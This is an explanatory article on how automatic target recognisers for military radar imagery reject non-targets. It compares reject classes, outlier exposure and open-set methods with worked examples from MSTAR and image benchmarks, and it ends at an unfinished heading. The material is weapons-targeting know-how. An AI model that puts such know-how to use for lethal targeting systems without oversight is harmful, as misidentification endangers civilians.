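# Can a single "not a target" class cover everything a battlefield target recogniser must reject?

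## What a target recogniser has to reject

Automatic target recognition software finds military objects, such as tanks and missile launchers, in sensor data and identifies their type. The data can come from radar, infrared or video cameras, or laser scanners. A target recogniser works from a fixed list of target types. Everything else in the scene is clutter, whether natural, such as rocks and trees, or man-made, such as barns, fences, burnt-out wrecks and farm lorries. Most of any landscape is clutter, so a recogniser should reject most of what it examines.

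Armed forces wanted such software because their sensors produced more imagery than people could read. One drone in development in 1997 would cover 140,000 square kilometres in a day. In *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997) described a recogniser that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, had developed for this purpose. They wrote that seven image analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, while two analysts and a supervisor could produce one in five minutes with the new system.

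### Radar images and the recognition chain

Much of the evidence on rejection comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A radar on an aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its path, which gives a small antenna the resolution of a very long one. According to *Synthetic Aperture Radar*, a leaflet from Sandia, a US national laboratory that builds such sensors, the images show details as small as four inches, by day or night and in bad weather.

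Radar images look little like photographs. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, and the points come from surfaces that bounce the pulse straight back. In Novak's images of an M35 truck, one bright return came from the corner where two walls of the cargo bed meet its floor, and many other objects have corners like that. The same vehicle can also look different from one image to the next, because even a fairly small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of it dominate the image (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*).

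Zhou and colleagues trace the usual chain of processing to Lincoln Laboratory's work of 1993. It has a prescreener, a discriminator and a classifier, and recent authors often lump the first two together as "detection". The 1997 system shows what each stage does:

- The prescreener compares each pixel with the ground around it, flags unusually bright ones, and cuts out a small image, or chip, around each cluster. On 30 square kilometres of clutter it flagged 905 false objects, about 30 per square kilometre, at a setting that caught 95% of the 1,528 target images.
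- The discriminator measures properties such as the object's diameter and the texture of its bright points, and discards chips that look unlike targets. It removed 875 of the 905 false objects, and detection fell to 90%.
- The classifier compares each surviving chip with stored templates of ten vehicle types, and returns "unknown" if none fits well enough. Three false objects got through, or 0.1 per square kilometre, with detection down to about 80%.

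Every stage rejects some real targets along with the false ones. At the last rate, 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, the drone would raise 14,000 false alarms a day if all the ground it covered resembled the test area.

Many later detectors combine the steps of the chain in a single neural network that proposes regions of the image and scores each one against the list of types. The network still ends by either assigning each region to a listed type or rejecting it.

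### Why a softmax over targets always names a target

A neural-network classifier first turns a chip into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. It then computes one score, or logit, for each listed type. Writing z for the feature vector, the score for type k is

sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

where training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

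pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the list holds three Soviet-designed vehicles, the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry carrier and the BTR-70 wheeled carrier, and a chip of a T-72 gets scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%. Now suppose a boulder gets −6, −8 and −9. All three scores are far lower, as they should be, but the softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the boulder is labelled a T-72 with more confidence than the tank was. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it discards their overall level, which might have shown that nothing on the list fits.

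The probabilities must also add up to one over the target types, so with ten types the largest can never fall below 10%. A classifier that only reports the type with the largest probability therefore cannot output "none of these". Its design assumes that every input belongs to a class in the training data, which Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*.

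The problem is made worse because the decision region for each type can extend indefinitely past the training images. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so it keeps growing as they move in the favoured direction. Mahdavi and Carvalho give the example of a classifier that separates bicycles from aeroplanes by a flat boundary. An unfamiliar object far out on the aeroplane side is classified as an aeroplane, and its distance from the boundary counts as strong evidence. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) describes the same behaviour in object detectors, which often give unknown objects a known label with high confidence.

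If the network has an extra output for "none of the listed targets" and scores the boulder at 0 on it, the boulder's probability of rejection is 99.7%. But the network produces that score only if what it learned from sample non-targets carries over to this boulder.

### Four kinds of input

It helps to separate the inputs by what the recogniser has had a chance to learn about them:

- Listed targets are the types that it should name, at any viewing angle.
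- Training negatives are the non-target examples used to train a reject class, if there is one.
- Unseen clutter is ground, vegetation or building of a sort absent from training, such as desert scrub for a recogniser developed on farmland.
- Unseen objects are distinct things of a type absent from training: a new model of armoured vehicle, say, or a civilian machine that nobody thought to photograph.

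Miller and colleagues count both unseen clutter and unseen objects as "unknown unknowns". The finer division is worth keeping because the same system can handle the two very differently. Novak and colleagues left two vehicles, the M35 truck and the HMMWV (the Humvee), out of their classifier's training, so it should have called both unknown. On 1-metre imagery it did so for 185 of 196 M35 images but only 84 of 194 HMMWV images, and it labelled 71 of the other HMMWV images as M113s, a tracked troop carrier. The same classifier let through three of the 30 clutter chips that reached it, though the two tests may have used different rejection settings. Sharper images helped, and on 0.3-metre imagery a simpler version of the classifier called 187 of 244 HMMWV images unknown.

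To this radar, then, the HMMWV was a near negative, a non-target that looks much like a known target, whatever it looks like to a person. A grass field is a far negative. Unseen objects can be easy or hard to reject, and a single figure for "unknowns" does not separate the two.

A target recogniser's list of targets is finite and usually short. Sandia, for example, described a radar identifier that supported 34 military ground vehicles. But nobody can list everything a recogniser must reject. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* treats training on every possible unknown object as prohibitive, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of inputs that differ from the training data, describes the space of unknown samples as very large and hard to generalise to.

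A target recogniser can meet more kinds of non-target than its training negatives cover. Good results on new examples of the covered kinds show only that the training worked. They don't show which of the other kinds, if any, the recogniser also rejects.

### The MSTAR collection

Radar researchers have mostly tested rejection on one dataset, the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition collection (MSTAR), from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a Sandia radar gathered the images at one-foot resolution near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Each vehicle is centred in its own small image, or chip, and is seen from all sides and from several depression angles (how steeply the radar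 looks down).

*Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013) describes the usual benchmark, which has ten vehicle types: the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BMP-2, the BTR-60 and BTR-70, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck. Classifiers are trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15 degrees.

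A bulldozer and a truck are odd entries on a list of targets, and Wise and colleagues instead treat both as confusers, which are non-target objects that resemble targets. They also use SLICY, a machined test object made of simple reflecting shapes, as a confuser. Some earlier experiments that Srinivas cites had only three targets and used the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1 as confusers, though the 2S1 is a self-propelled gun and nearly all other work treats it as a target. Whether something is a target depends on the list each experiment uses, so two papers that both report "confuser rejection on MSTAR" may have tested rejection of different objects.

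MSTAR also holds 100 large scenes without target vehicles. Wise and colleagues ran a prescreener over them and sorted the 1,160 chips it flagged as target-like into six kinds. The largest group, 345 chips, shows isolated man-made objects such as small buildings and vehicles. Another 310 show isolated natural objects such as trees and rocks, and the rest show edges (fences, roads, tree lines, streams) or uniform areas (car parks, grass, forest canopy). The kit's "benign" mission uses the grass and canopy chips, and its "hard clutter" mission uses the isolated man-made objects. Srinivas sensibly ran separate rejection tests for targets against confusers and targets against clutter.

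The way the data were collected limits what they can show about unseen negatives. All the public clutter scenes come from the Alabama collection, so a reject class trained on some of them and tested on others is tested only on different parts of the same countryside. Novak and colleagues mention that the radar also recorded the vehicles and the clutter in different modes, with its beam held on the vehicles from all round but swept over the clutter in strips. A network could in principle learn to tell the modes apart and so appear to have learned to reject clutter.

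The remaining weakness is the ground behind the vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence that classifiers rely on it. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on the background alone, and it still named the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten types. In another, removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. High scores on MSTAR are now routine, but they are weak evidence that a network has learned what a tank looks like.

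### Measuring rejection

Most rejection methods produce a number for each input that says how target-like it is, and accept the input if the number clears a threshold. Lowering the threshold admits more targets and more clutter together. Four measures describe the trade:

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of targets accepted as targets | 450 of 500 tank chips accepted: 90% |
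| False alarm rate | Share of non-targets accepted as targets at a given setting | 20 of 1,000 clutter chips accepted: 2% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random target scores higher than a random non-target; 50% is chance | Targets score 0.9 and 0.6, non-targets 0.7 and 0.2; the target is ahead in three of four pairs: 75% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | False alarm rate once the threshold lets 95% of targets through | The threshold that passes 95 of 100 targets also passes 30 of 100 non-targets: 30% |

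AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. Wise and colleagues chose it to measure discrimination, and listed the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate as an alternative. AUROC is convenient because it covers all thresholds, so nobody has to pick one, but this also gives weight to thresholds that no user would choose.

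None of the four measures counts a T-72 accepted as a BMP-2 as an error, since both are targets. A false alarm rate also depends on which objects are counted. Novak's discriminator accepted 30 of 905 false objects, a rate of 3.3%, but those 905 were already the most target-like things in 30 square kilometres. The rate would be tiny if every patch of ground in the scene were counted. Radar engineers often avoid this problem by quoting false alarms per square kilometre.

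Designers have used three main methods to reject non-targets. A reject class is an extra output, trained on sample non-targets, that competes with the target types for each input. Threshold-based rejection discards an input when the score for its best target type is too low. Distance-based rejection discards an input when its feature vector lies too far from those of the known targets.

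## The case for one trained "not a target" class

A recogniser with K target types and a reject class has K + 1 outputs. The reject class is practical to add because non-targets are easy to collect and the training hardly changes. A bolder argument for it is that a network trained on enough different non-targets will also reject kinds it was not trained on.

### The extra output and its loss

Suppose a recogniser has three outputs: tank, truck and reject. For one image chip, their scores are 4, 1 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives softmax probabilities of 84% tank, 4% truck and 11% reject. A boulder with scores of 1, 0 and 3 gets 11% tank, 4% truck and 84% reject. Without the reject output, the boulder would have been scored as 73% tank.

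Designers label every training negative K + 1 and then use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output:

L = average over targets of [−log p_y(x)] + average over negatives of [−log p_{K+1}(x)]

Here x is a chip and y is its true type. The boulder's loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17. If it had received the first chip's scores, its loss would have been −log 0.11, or 2.17, and training would have adjusted each score in proportion to its output's error. The reject score would have risen in proportion to 0.89, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, and the tank score would have fallen in proportion to 0.84. So each negative also trains the tank output to give non-tanks lower scores.

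### Why detectors adopted it

Once people have drawn a box round each target in a detector's training images, every region outside the boxes is a labelled non-target, and one image can supply thousands. Radar clutter is just as easy to collect. A prescreener run over empty scenes, as with MSTAR, picks out the sort of chips that a classifier has to reject in use. Target examples are much harder to get, because somebody has to find a vehicle such as a T-72 and image it from all sides.

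Adding the class also changes the method very little. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) report that, for general image classifiers, the loss has no new settings to tune, the network needs no redesign, and rejection at run time takes one ordinary pass through the network. Some rival methods first alter each image slightly, which takes extra computation for every input.

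Adding the class to a finished recogniser is less convenient. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares rejection methods on photographs of plant diseases, reports that a new class disrupts the features a network has already learned, so the researchers went back to general-purpose starting weights and trained again.

### Outlier exposure

A close relative of the reject class uses the same negatives without the extra output. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be as unsure as possible on sample non-targets. Their loss is

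L = average over targets of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over negatives of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

The second term is smallest when every type gets the same probability, 1/K. A recogniser with only tank and truck outputs would learn to give a boulder a probability of 50% for each. It can then reject any chip whose largest probability falls below a threshold. The weight λ sets how much the negatives count, and it was 0.5 for images.

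They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. The negatives came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of web pictures of the same size, from which they removed anything that also appeared in CIFAR. They took classifiers that were already trained, trained them for ten more rounds with the negatives, and tested them on eight other sets of images. Mean AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9% for the CIFAR-100 classifier and from 89.3% to 97.8% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

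Some of the gains support the bolder claim. A classifier of house numbers was already good at rejecting emojis and other icons, and training it with web photographs as negatives raised its AUROC from 96.4% to 99.8%. The negatives also didn't have to cover everything. The researchers tested a CIFAR-10 classifier using average precision, a measure that rewards rejecting unknowns without also rejecting known objects. It scored 78.5% with negatives from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% with 30, and the score barely changed beyond 50.

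Results on near negatives were mixed. The CIFAR-10 classifier improved from 87.9% to 93.3% against CIFAR-100 images. The negatives hardly helped two classifiers that started out poor at telling unseen classes from their own. The CIFAR-100 classifier went from 75.4% to 75.7% against CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier of 365 kinds of place went from 61.5% to 63.1% against 69 kinds of place it had not seen.

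Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class and reported that it was "not as competitive" as their own method.

### The abstaining classifier of 2021

Thulasidasan and colleagues tried to overturn that judgement. They trained CIFAR classifiers with an extra "abstention" output, using 100,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as negatives. They compared these classifiers with outlier exposure and two distance-based methods, the Mahalanobis detector and OpenMax. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance in the network's features and adjusts for each type's spread. OpenMax measures how far an image's scores lie from the average for its type. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known types. The comparison with outlier exposure used a different network, so the table has a separate reject-class column for it.

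| Test images | Reject class | Mahalanobis | OpenMax | Reject class (second network) | Outlier exposure (second network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.9% | 84.4% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 98.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 97.7% | 83.4% |
| Places365 | 92.7% | not tested | 81.1% | 94.0% | 86.5% |
| Everyday objects (Tiny ImageNet) | 97.1% | 87.9% | 81.2% | not tested | not tested |
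| Random noise | 99.5% | not tested | 89.4% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

The reject class does better in most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin, but the competing methods may not have been at their strongest. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a plain threshold on the largest softmax probability scored 87.9% on the LSUN scenes, above both distance-based methods. The outlier exposure figures came from the 2018 paper, whose classifiers were trained on negatives only in those ten extra rounds. Training with negatives from the start worked better in that paper, cutting the error at a strict threshold on CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 6.2%. At least part of the reject class's lead could come from that difference in training.

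A bigger doubt is that the test images may resemble the training negatives. None of the test sets supplied those negatives, but 100,000 random pictures from the web almost certainly include plenty of rooms, streets and everyday objects. The reject class did best on scenes and objects and worst on close-up house numbers, which were probably rarer among the negatives. The second network's results on noise, which resembles no photograph, had a standard deviation of about 12 points over five training runs.

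Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained classifiers for both CIFAR collections but never tested a classifier for one on images from the other, which would have been the obvious hard test with near negatives. In their text experiments, a film-review classifier with Wikipedia sentences as its negatives scored 99.4% against another set of reviews but only 70.7% against image captions, where outlier exposure scored 88.3%.

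*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, for signals that vary over time, in which the training and test negatives differ in kind as well as in dataset. If the test uses near negatives, training may use only far ones, and vice versa. By that standard, we can learn a lot from the 2021 results about rejecting new examples of roughly familiar kinds, but much less about rejecting kinds that were missing from training.

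### The quantities behind the scores

By 2021 there were two ways of using the same negatives, and reports conflicted about which was better. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) explained most of the disagreement by working out what each method computes when it learns perfectly.

Two quantities are enough. Let t be the probability that a chip is a target rather than one of the training negatives, and let qₖ be the probability that it is of type k if it is a target. Bayes' rule gives the first:

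t = π·f(x) / [π·f(x) + (1 − π)·g(x)]

where f(x) says how common chips like x are among the targets, g(x) says how common they are among the negatives, and π is the share of targets in the training mix. A network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly outputs the true probability of each label, so the rest follows from how each method labels its data:

- A target/non-target discriminator, which has a single output and ignores types, gives t.
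- A reject class gives pₖ = t·qₖ for each type and 1 − t for rejection.
- With outlier exposure a chip carries its type label with probability t and the even label, 1/K for every type, with probability 1 − t. The output is the mixture pₖ = t·qₖ + (1 − t)/K, with λ standing in for the ratio of negatives to targets.

A user who wants a single number for accepting or rejecting a chip can therefore choose among three scores. Write m for the largest of the qₖ:

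- target score: 1 − p_{K+1} = t
- best-type score: the largest pₖ of a reject-class network, t·m
- outlier exposure score: the largest pₖ of an outlier exposure network, t·(m − 1/K) + 1/K

The table below gives the scores for the tank and truck recogniser, where K is 2. The first two rows are the chips from the worked example, and the others are hypothetical.

| Chip | t | m | Target score | Best-type score | Outlier exposure score |
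|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (4, 1, 2) | 89% | 95% | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Boulder (1, 0, 3) | 16% | 73% | 16% | 11% | 54% |
| Vehicle, type unclear | 96% | 50% | 96% | 48% | 50% |
| Obvious rock | 2% | 50% | 2% | 1% | 50% |

All three scores put the tank above the boulder, but the last two rows show a difference. Outlier exposure gives the unclear vehicle and the obvious rock exactly the same score, because it uses an even spread over types to represent both "not a target" and "a target of unclear type". Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that sorts one-euro coins by country. One side of the coin is the same everywhere, so a photograph of that side gets an even spread, and so does a poker chip. A reject class easily separates the two. For a target recogniser, the equivalent of the coin's common side is an armoured vehicle seen from an angle that hides its type,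 which an operator would certainly want to hear about. This is the best theoretical argument for the extra output over outlier exposure.

The even label also loses information, according to *AOE* (2026), a paper on improving outlier exposure, because some negatives look more like one known type than another. The paper replaces the even label with less even ones, based on the network's own predictions, that keep some of the differences between types.

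The derivation also gives the reject class its strongest guarantee. If the non-targets met in use follow the same distribution as the training negatives, no other score ranks chips better than t. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* likewise calls an explicit extra class "an upper bound of sorts" when the negatives are known in advance, though it considers that a demanding assumption. The guarantee covers only the training mix. The main objection to the reject class starts from the fact that the formula for t does not determine what a network will output for a chip that is rare among both targets and negatives.

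### Equal methods, unequal negatives

Real networks don't learn perfectly, so Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the theory by training every method with the same architecture and schedule on five pairings of known classes and negatives. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, a plain classifier trained without negatives accepted 61% of unknown images on average. Outlier exposure accepted 19.5%, a reject class 19.3% with the target score and 19.6% with the best-type score, and a discriminator that shared its network with a classifier 18.9%. The differences among the methods trained with negatives are too small to matter. The gaps that earlier papers reported between outlier exposure and the reject class probably came more from how each team trained its networks than from the methods.

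Adding the extra class did not reduce accuracy on known classes either. On CIFAR-100, the reject-class network classified 77.6% of known images correctly, against 77.2% for the plain classifier.

The averages don't show how performance varies with the kind of unknown. The next table gives AUROC for CIFAR-100 classifiers whose negatives came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. CIFAR-10 is the near test because its cars and lorries resemble CIFAR-100 classes such as "pickup truck".

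| Method | Classrooms | Uniform noise | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no negatives | 79.1% | 96.0% | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 99.0% | 89.5% | 76.0% |
| Reject class, best-type score | 100.0% | 99.9% | 90.5% | 74.9% |
| Reject class, target score | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 60.5% |

Every method trained on negatives was close to perfect at rejecting classroom images and noise. On CIFAR-10, none beat the plain classifier, even with nine million negatives. The reject probability alone scored 60.5%, much worse than the 76.1% achieved without negatives.

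This is probably because t measures whether an image looks more like the known types or more like the training negatives. Both CIFAR collections come from the same pool of tiny web pictures, so a CIFAR-10 lorry looks more like the known images than like an OpenImages photograph. The best-type score is less affected because it also depends on how well the lorry fits a particular type.

Changing the negatives supports this reading. When the researchers used 80 Million Tiny Images, the pool from which CIFAR was drawn, as negatives, the target score reached 79.2% on the same test and the best-type score 79.3%, against 75.3% for the plain classifier. (Its creators have since withdrawn Tiny Images because it contained offensive pictures.) The gain was bigger when CIFAR-10 supplied the known types and CIFAR-100 the unknown, with 87.8% for the plain classifier and 95.0% for the reject class with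 the best-type score. This favours the reject class, because it suggests that negatives from the right source help even against near unknowns. For a radar recogniser, the right source would be clutter and civilian vehicles recorded by the same sensor in the same way.

Negatives from the wrong source can be useless. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as the only negatives for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the target score separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers perfectly, but it got only 58.3% against uniform noise, where the best-type score got 91.1%. They also warn that when the negatives had been shrunk with a different resizing method from the known images, the network learned to spot the resizing, reached perfect training accuracy and failed on every other test set. A network could take the same shortcut on MSTAR, because the radar recorded its vehicles and clutter in different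 modes.

They advise a user who doesn't know what will turn up to train a reject class, or a discriminator alongside the classifier, and to use the best-type score. That is a sensible default, and it means the strongest case for the reject class depends on using all K + 1 outputs. A recogniser that uses only the reject probability loses most of its protection when the unknowns resemble the targets.

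### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of this family mostly use outlier exposure, so they bear on the reject class through the equivalence between the two methods, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked on fairly modest networks. Still, the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) concludes that methods trained on sample outliers generally do better than those that aren't, because they have more information to learn from.

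The most relevant of these results for target recognition comes from an object detector. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) used outlier exposure to train the part of the detector that classifies objects, with OpenImages photographs as negatives after a check for overlap with the known classes. AUROC was 90.2% on objects from another collection, COCO, compared with 88.7% when the same detector was trained on artificial outliers and no outside images. Real negatives improved the result by only 1.5 points, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on having seen real unknown objects.

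Outlier exposure still fails on some inputs that look nothing like the negatives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier better at rejecting most sets of new classes, but not the handwritten digits in MNIST. The method also made the classifier less accurate on known objects under changed conditions.

The hardest of the recent tests draws the known classes and the negatives from one source. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as the known types and 800 others as negatives. Averaged over several test sets, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the known images, it also accepted 69% of the unknown ones. The paper's own variant reduced that to 64%, but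 its AUROC was lower, at 80.8%. A recogniser with either false alarm rate would accept most of the unfamiliar objects it met as targets.

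## The case that the class covers only the negatives it was shown

The guarantee for the reject class holds only if non-targets in the field follow the same distribution as the training negatives. Critics expect that they often won't, and that training then doesn't constrain the network's output for them.

### A finite sample of an endless set

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, start from the premise that a system has a finite list of classes to name and infinitely many unknown classes to reject. Training can use examples of only some of the unknown classes, and the rest first appear when the system is in use.

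A reject class therefore depends on an assumption, which the paper writes out as a formula. Suppose the network gives every training negative a probability of rejection close to 1. The designer then assumes that, for any unseen negative z and any target type k,

p_{K+1}(z) > p_k(z)

so that the network rejects z too. The loss does nothing to enforce this. It has terms for targets and for training negatives but none for z, and two networks that fit the training data equally well can treat z differently.

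Dhamija and colleagues think standard tests don't reveal the problem. The assumption is true by construction on PASCAL and COCO, two photo collections that researchers use to compare object detectors, presumably because the test and training backgrounds come from the same source. The team knew of no earlier formal test of a background class on unknown kinds of object.

The infinite number of unknown classes supports the argument only if non-targets don't resemble each other the way images of a single target do. A T-72 can also produce endlessly many different images, yet a classifier can learn to recognise one from a limited set because new images resemble the old ones. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) quotes Zhou and Huang on the difference: "All positive examples are alike; each negative example is negative in its own way." That is plausible for cranes,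 boulders and wrecks but less so for grass, since one field looks much like another, so the argument should apply more to unseen objects than to unseen clutter.

Scheirer and colleagues add that even if a designer knew every negative class, there would generally be too few target examples to balance such a large sample of negatives.

To measure how incomplete the training classes are, Scheirer and colleagues define the openness of a problem:

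openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

A recogniser trained on ten target types and six kinds of clutter has 16 training classes. If it meets a total of 50 classes in use, the openness is 27%, and with 1,000 classes, it is 82%. The measure is rough, because it gives −11% instead of zero when the recogniser meets no new classes. It also ignores how alike the classes are, so 34 new kinds of shrub raise the openness as much as 34 new kinds of armoured vehicle.

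### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the part of feature space far from known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a target label there.

A small example shows what can happen. Take a recogniser with one target type, a reject class, and feature vectors of only two numbers, x and y. The targets cluster near (3, 0) and the training negatives near (−3, 0). After training, the target score is x and the reject score is −x, so the softmax gives

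p_target = exp(x) / [exp(x) + exp(−x)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)]

The network gives a typical target a 99.75% probability of being a target and a typical training negative 0.25%, so the training seems to have worked. Now suppose that a new piece of clutter, perhaps a crane, has features (10, 8). Its scores are 10 and −10, so its probability of being a target is 99.9999998%. This is higher than a typical target's probability, even though the crane is 10.6 units from the middle of the targets and the negatives are only 6 units from the targets.

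The y value of 8 is the clearest sign that the crane is something new, but it doesn't affect the result. Every training example had a y value near 0, so y didn't help to separate targets from negatives, and training gave it no weight.

More careful training on the same data would not help. Suppose that both clusters are round, with a standard deviation of 1, and that targets and negatives are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the quantity t from the previous section as 1 / [1 + exp(−6x)], which is even closer to 100% for the crane. Almost no target would have the crane's features, (10, 8), but a training negative would have them far more rarely still, and t depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. "Target" would therefore be the right answer if the crane had to be either a target or a training negative.

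Scheirer and colleagues define open space risk as the share of the target-labelled space that is open:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the recogniser accepts x as a target and 0 elsewhere, S is a large ball that contains the training targets, and O is the open space inside S. The definition needs a rule for what counts as far. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, gives a rule from later work that removes a small ball of radius r around every training sample and counts the rest as open.

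In the example, let S have a radius of 20 around the origin and treat everything within 2 units of (3, 0) as near. The recogniser accepts the half of S where x is positive, an area of 628, and only 13 of that is near the targets, so the open space risk is 98%. If S has a radius of 100, the risk is 99.9%. Ordinary training takes no account of this, because it minimises only the error on training data. Scheirer and colleagues propose to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

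R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f)

where R_E is the training error and λ sets its weight.

Papers differ on which samples count as known. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) measures distance from the training targets only, while the survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) measures it from the training negatives as well. The survey's definition suits a reject class better, since each new kind of training negative then reduces the open space. The choice makes no difference in the example, because the recogniser already rejects everything near its training negatives. For several target types, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) adds up the open regions that the classifier assigns to any of them.

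Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, that adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the target label covers only a strip. A strip from x = 1 to x = 5 would exclude the crane but still include an object at (3, 50).

Open space risk measures volume, and real objects don't spread evenly through feature space. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula for it only one theoretical possibility. Measurements by Dhamija and colleagues suggest that the crane is an unfavourable case. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, and its feature vectors averaged 95 in length for digits and 32 for unknown inputs. Most unknowns were therefore closer to the origin, where the softmax is less confident. But after they added a reject class, many characters from an unseen alphabet still overlapped with digits far from the origin and got high probabilities.

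### One region for unlike things

Dhamija and colleagues also object that a single output for all non-targets requires the features of every unknown thing to be in one region of feature space, whatever the thing looks like. A target recogniser would have to put forest canopy, a barn and a burnt-out tank in that region, although the burnt-out tank has much more in common with a working tank than with trees.

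This is quite a strong restriction. The network rejects a feature vector z when the reject score is higher than the score of every target type:

(w_{K+1} − w_k) · z + b_{K+1} − b_k > 0 for every k

Each of these inequalities has a flat boundary, so together they define a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region is also inside it. If tanks lie between hedges and barns in feature space, the network can't reject both hedges and barns without also rejecting tanks. Training has to move the features until all the negatives are on the same side of the tanks. It can do that for the training negatives, but not for objects it has no examples of.

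A convex region also can't surround the targets. If features can take any value, a recogniser that rejected everything beyond a certain distance in every direction would also have to reject everything within that distance. This argument follows from the form of the network's last layer, though the 2018 paper doesn't make it. The argument is weaker for networks whose features can't be negative, as in many modern designs, because those features don't extend in all directions.

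### Two losses without a reject output

Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses that train on negatives without adding an extra output. One of them, the Entropic Open-Set loss, is the same as outlier exposure (published the same year) with λ set to 1.

The paper proves that, if the last layer has no constants bₖ, a feature vector of zero minimises the loss for a negative, since every score is then zero and every type gets the same probability. But other vectors can minimise it too. Suppose a recogniser's two features are its tank score and its truck score. A negative at (4, 4) gets 50% for each type, so the loss is already at its minimum and training on it won't move this long vector towards zero.

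The Objectosphere loss adds a term for the length of the feature vector F:

- for a target: λ · max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for a negative: λ · ‖F‖²

The loss penalises vectors for targets if they are shorter than a set length ξ, and vectors for negatives if they have any length above zero. The paper proves that the loss for a negative then has its only minimum at zero. At run time the user can multiply the largest softmax probability by the vector's length, a version the researchers call "scaled".

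| Feature vector | Largest probability | Length | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tank (4, 0) | 98% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Vehicle, type unclear (4, 4) | 50% | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Clutter slightly like a tank (0.4, 0) | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rock (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Vector length lets the recogniser separate an armoured vehicle of unclear type from a rock, which outlier exposure can't do with the softmax alone. As the third row shows, the method avoids putting all non-targets in a separate region, because a clutter vector can point in the same direction as a tank's as long as it is short. The researchers also suggest that the network can then use its capacity for the known classes instead of learning features specific to non-targets.

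The method requires choosing two more settings, λ and ξ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the negative classes and testing on the other half, which is sensible but adds computation.

### Digits, letters and unseen alphabets

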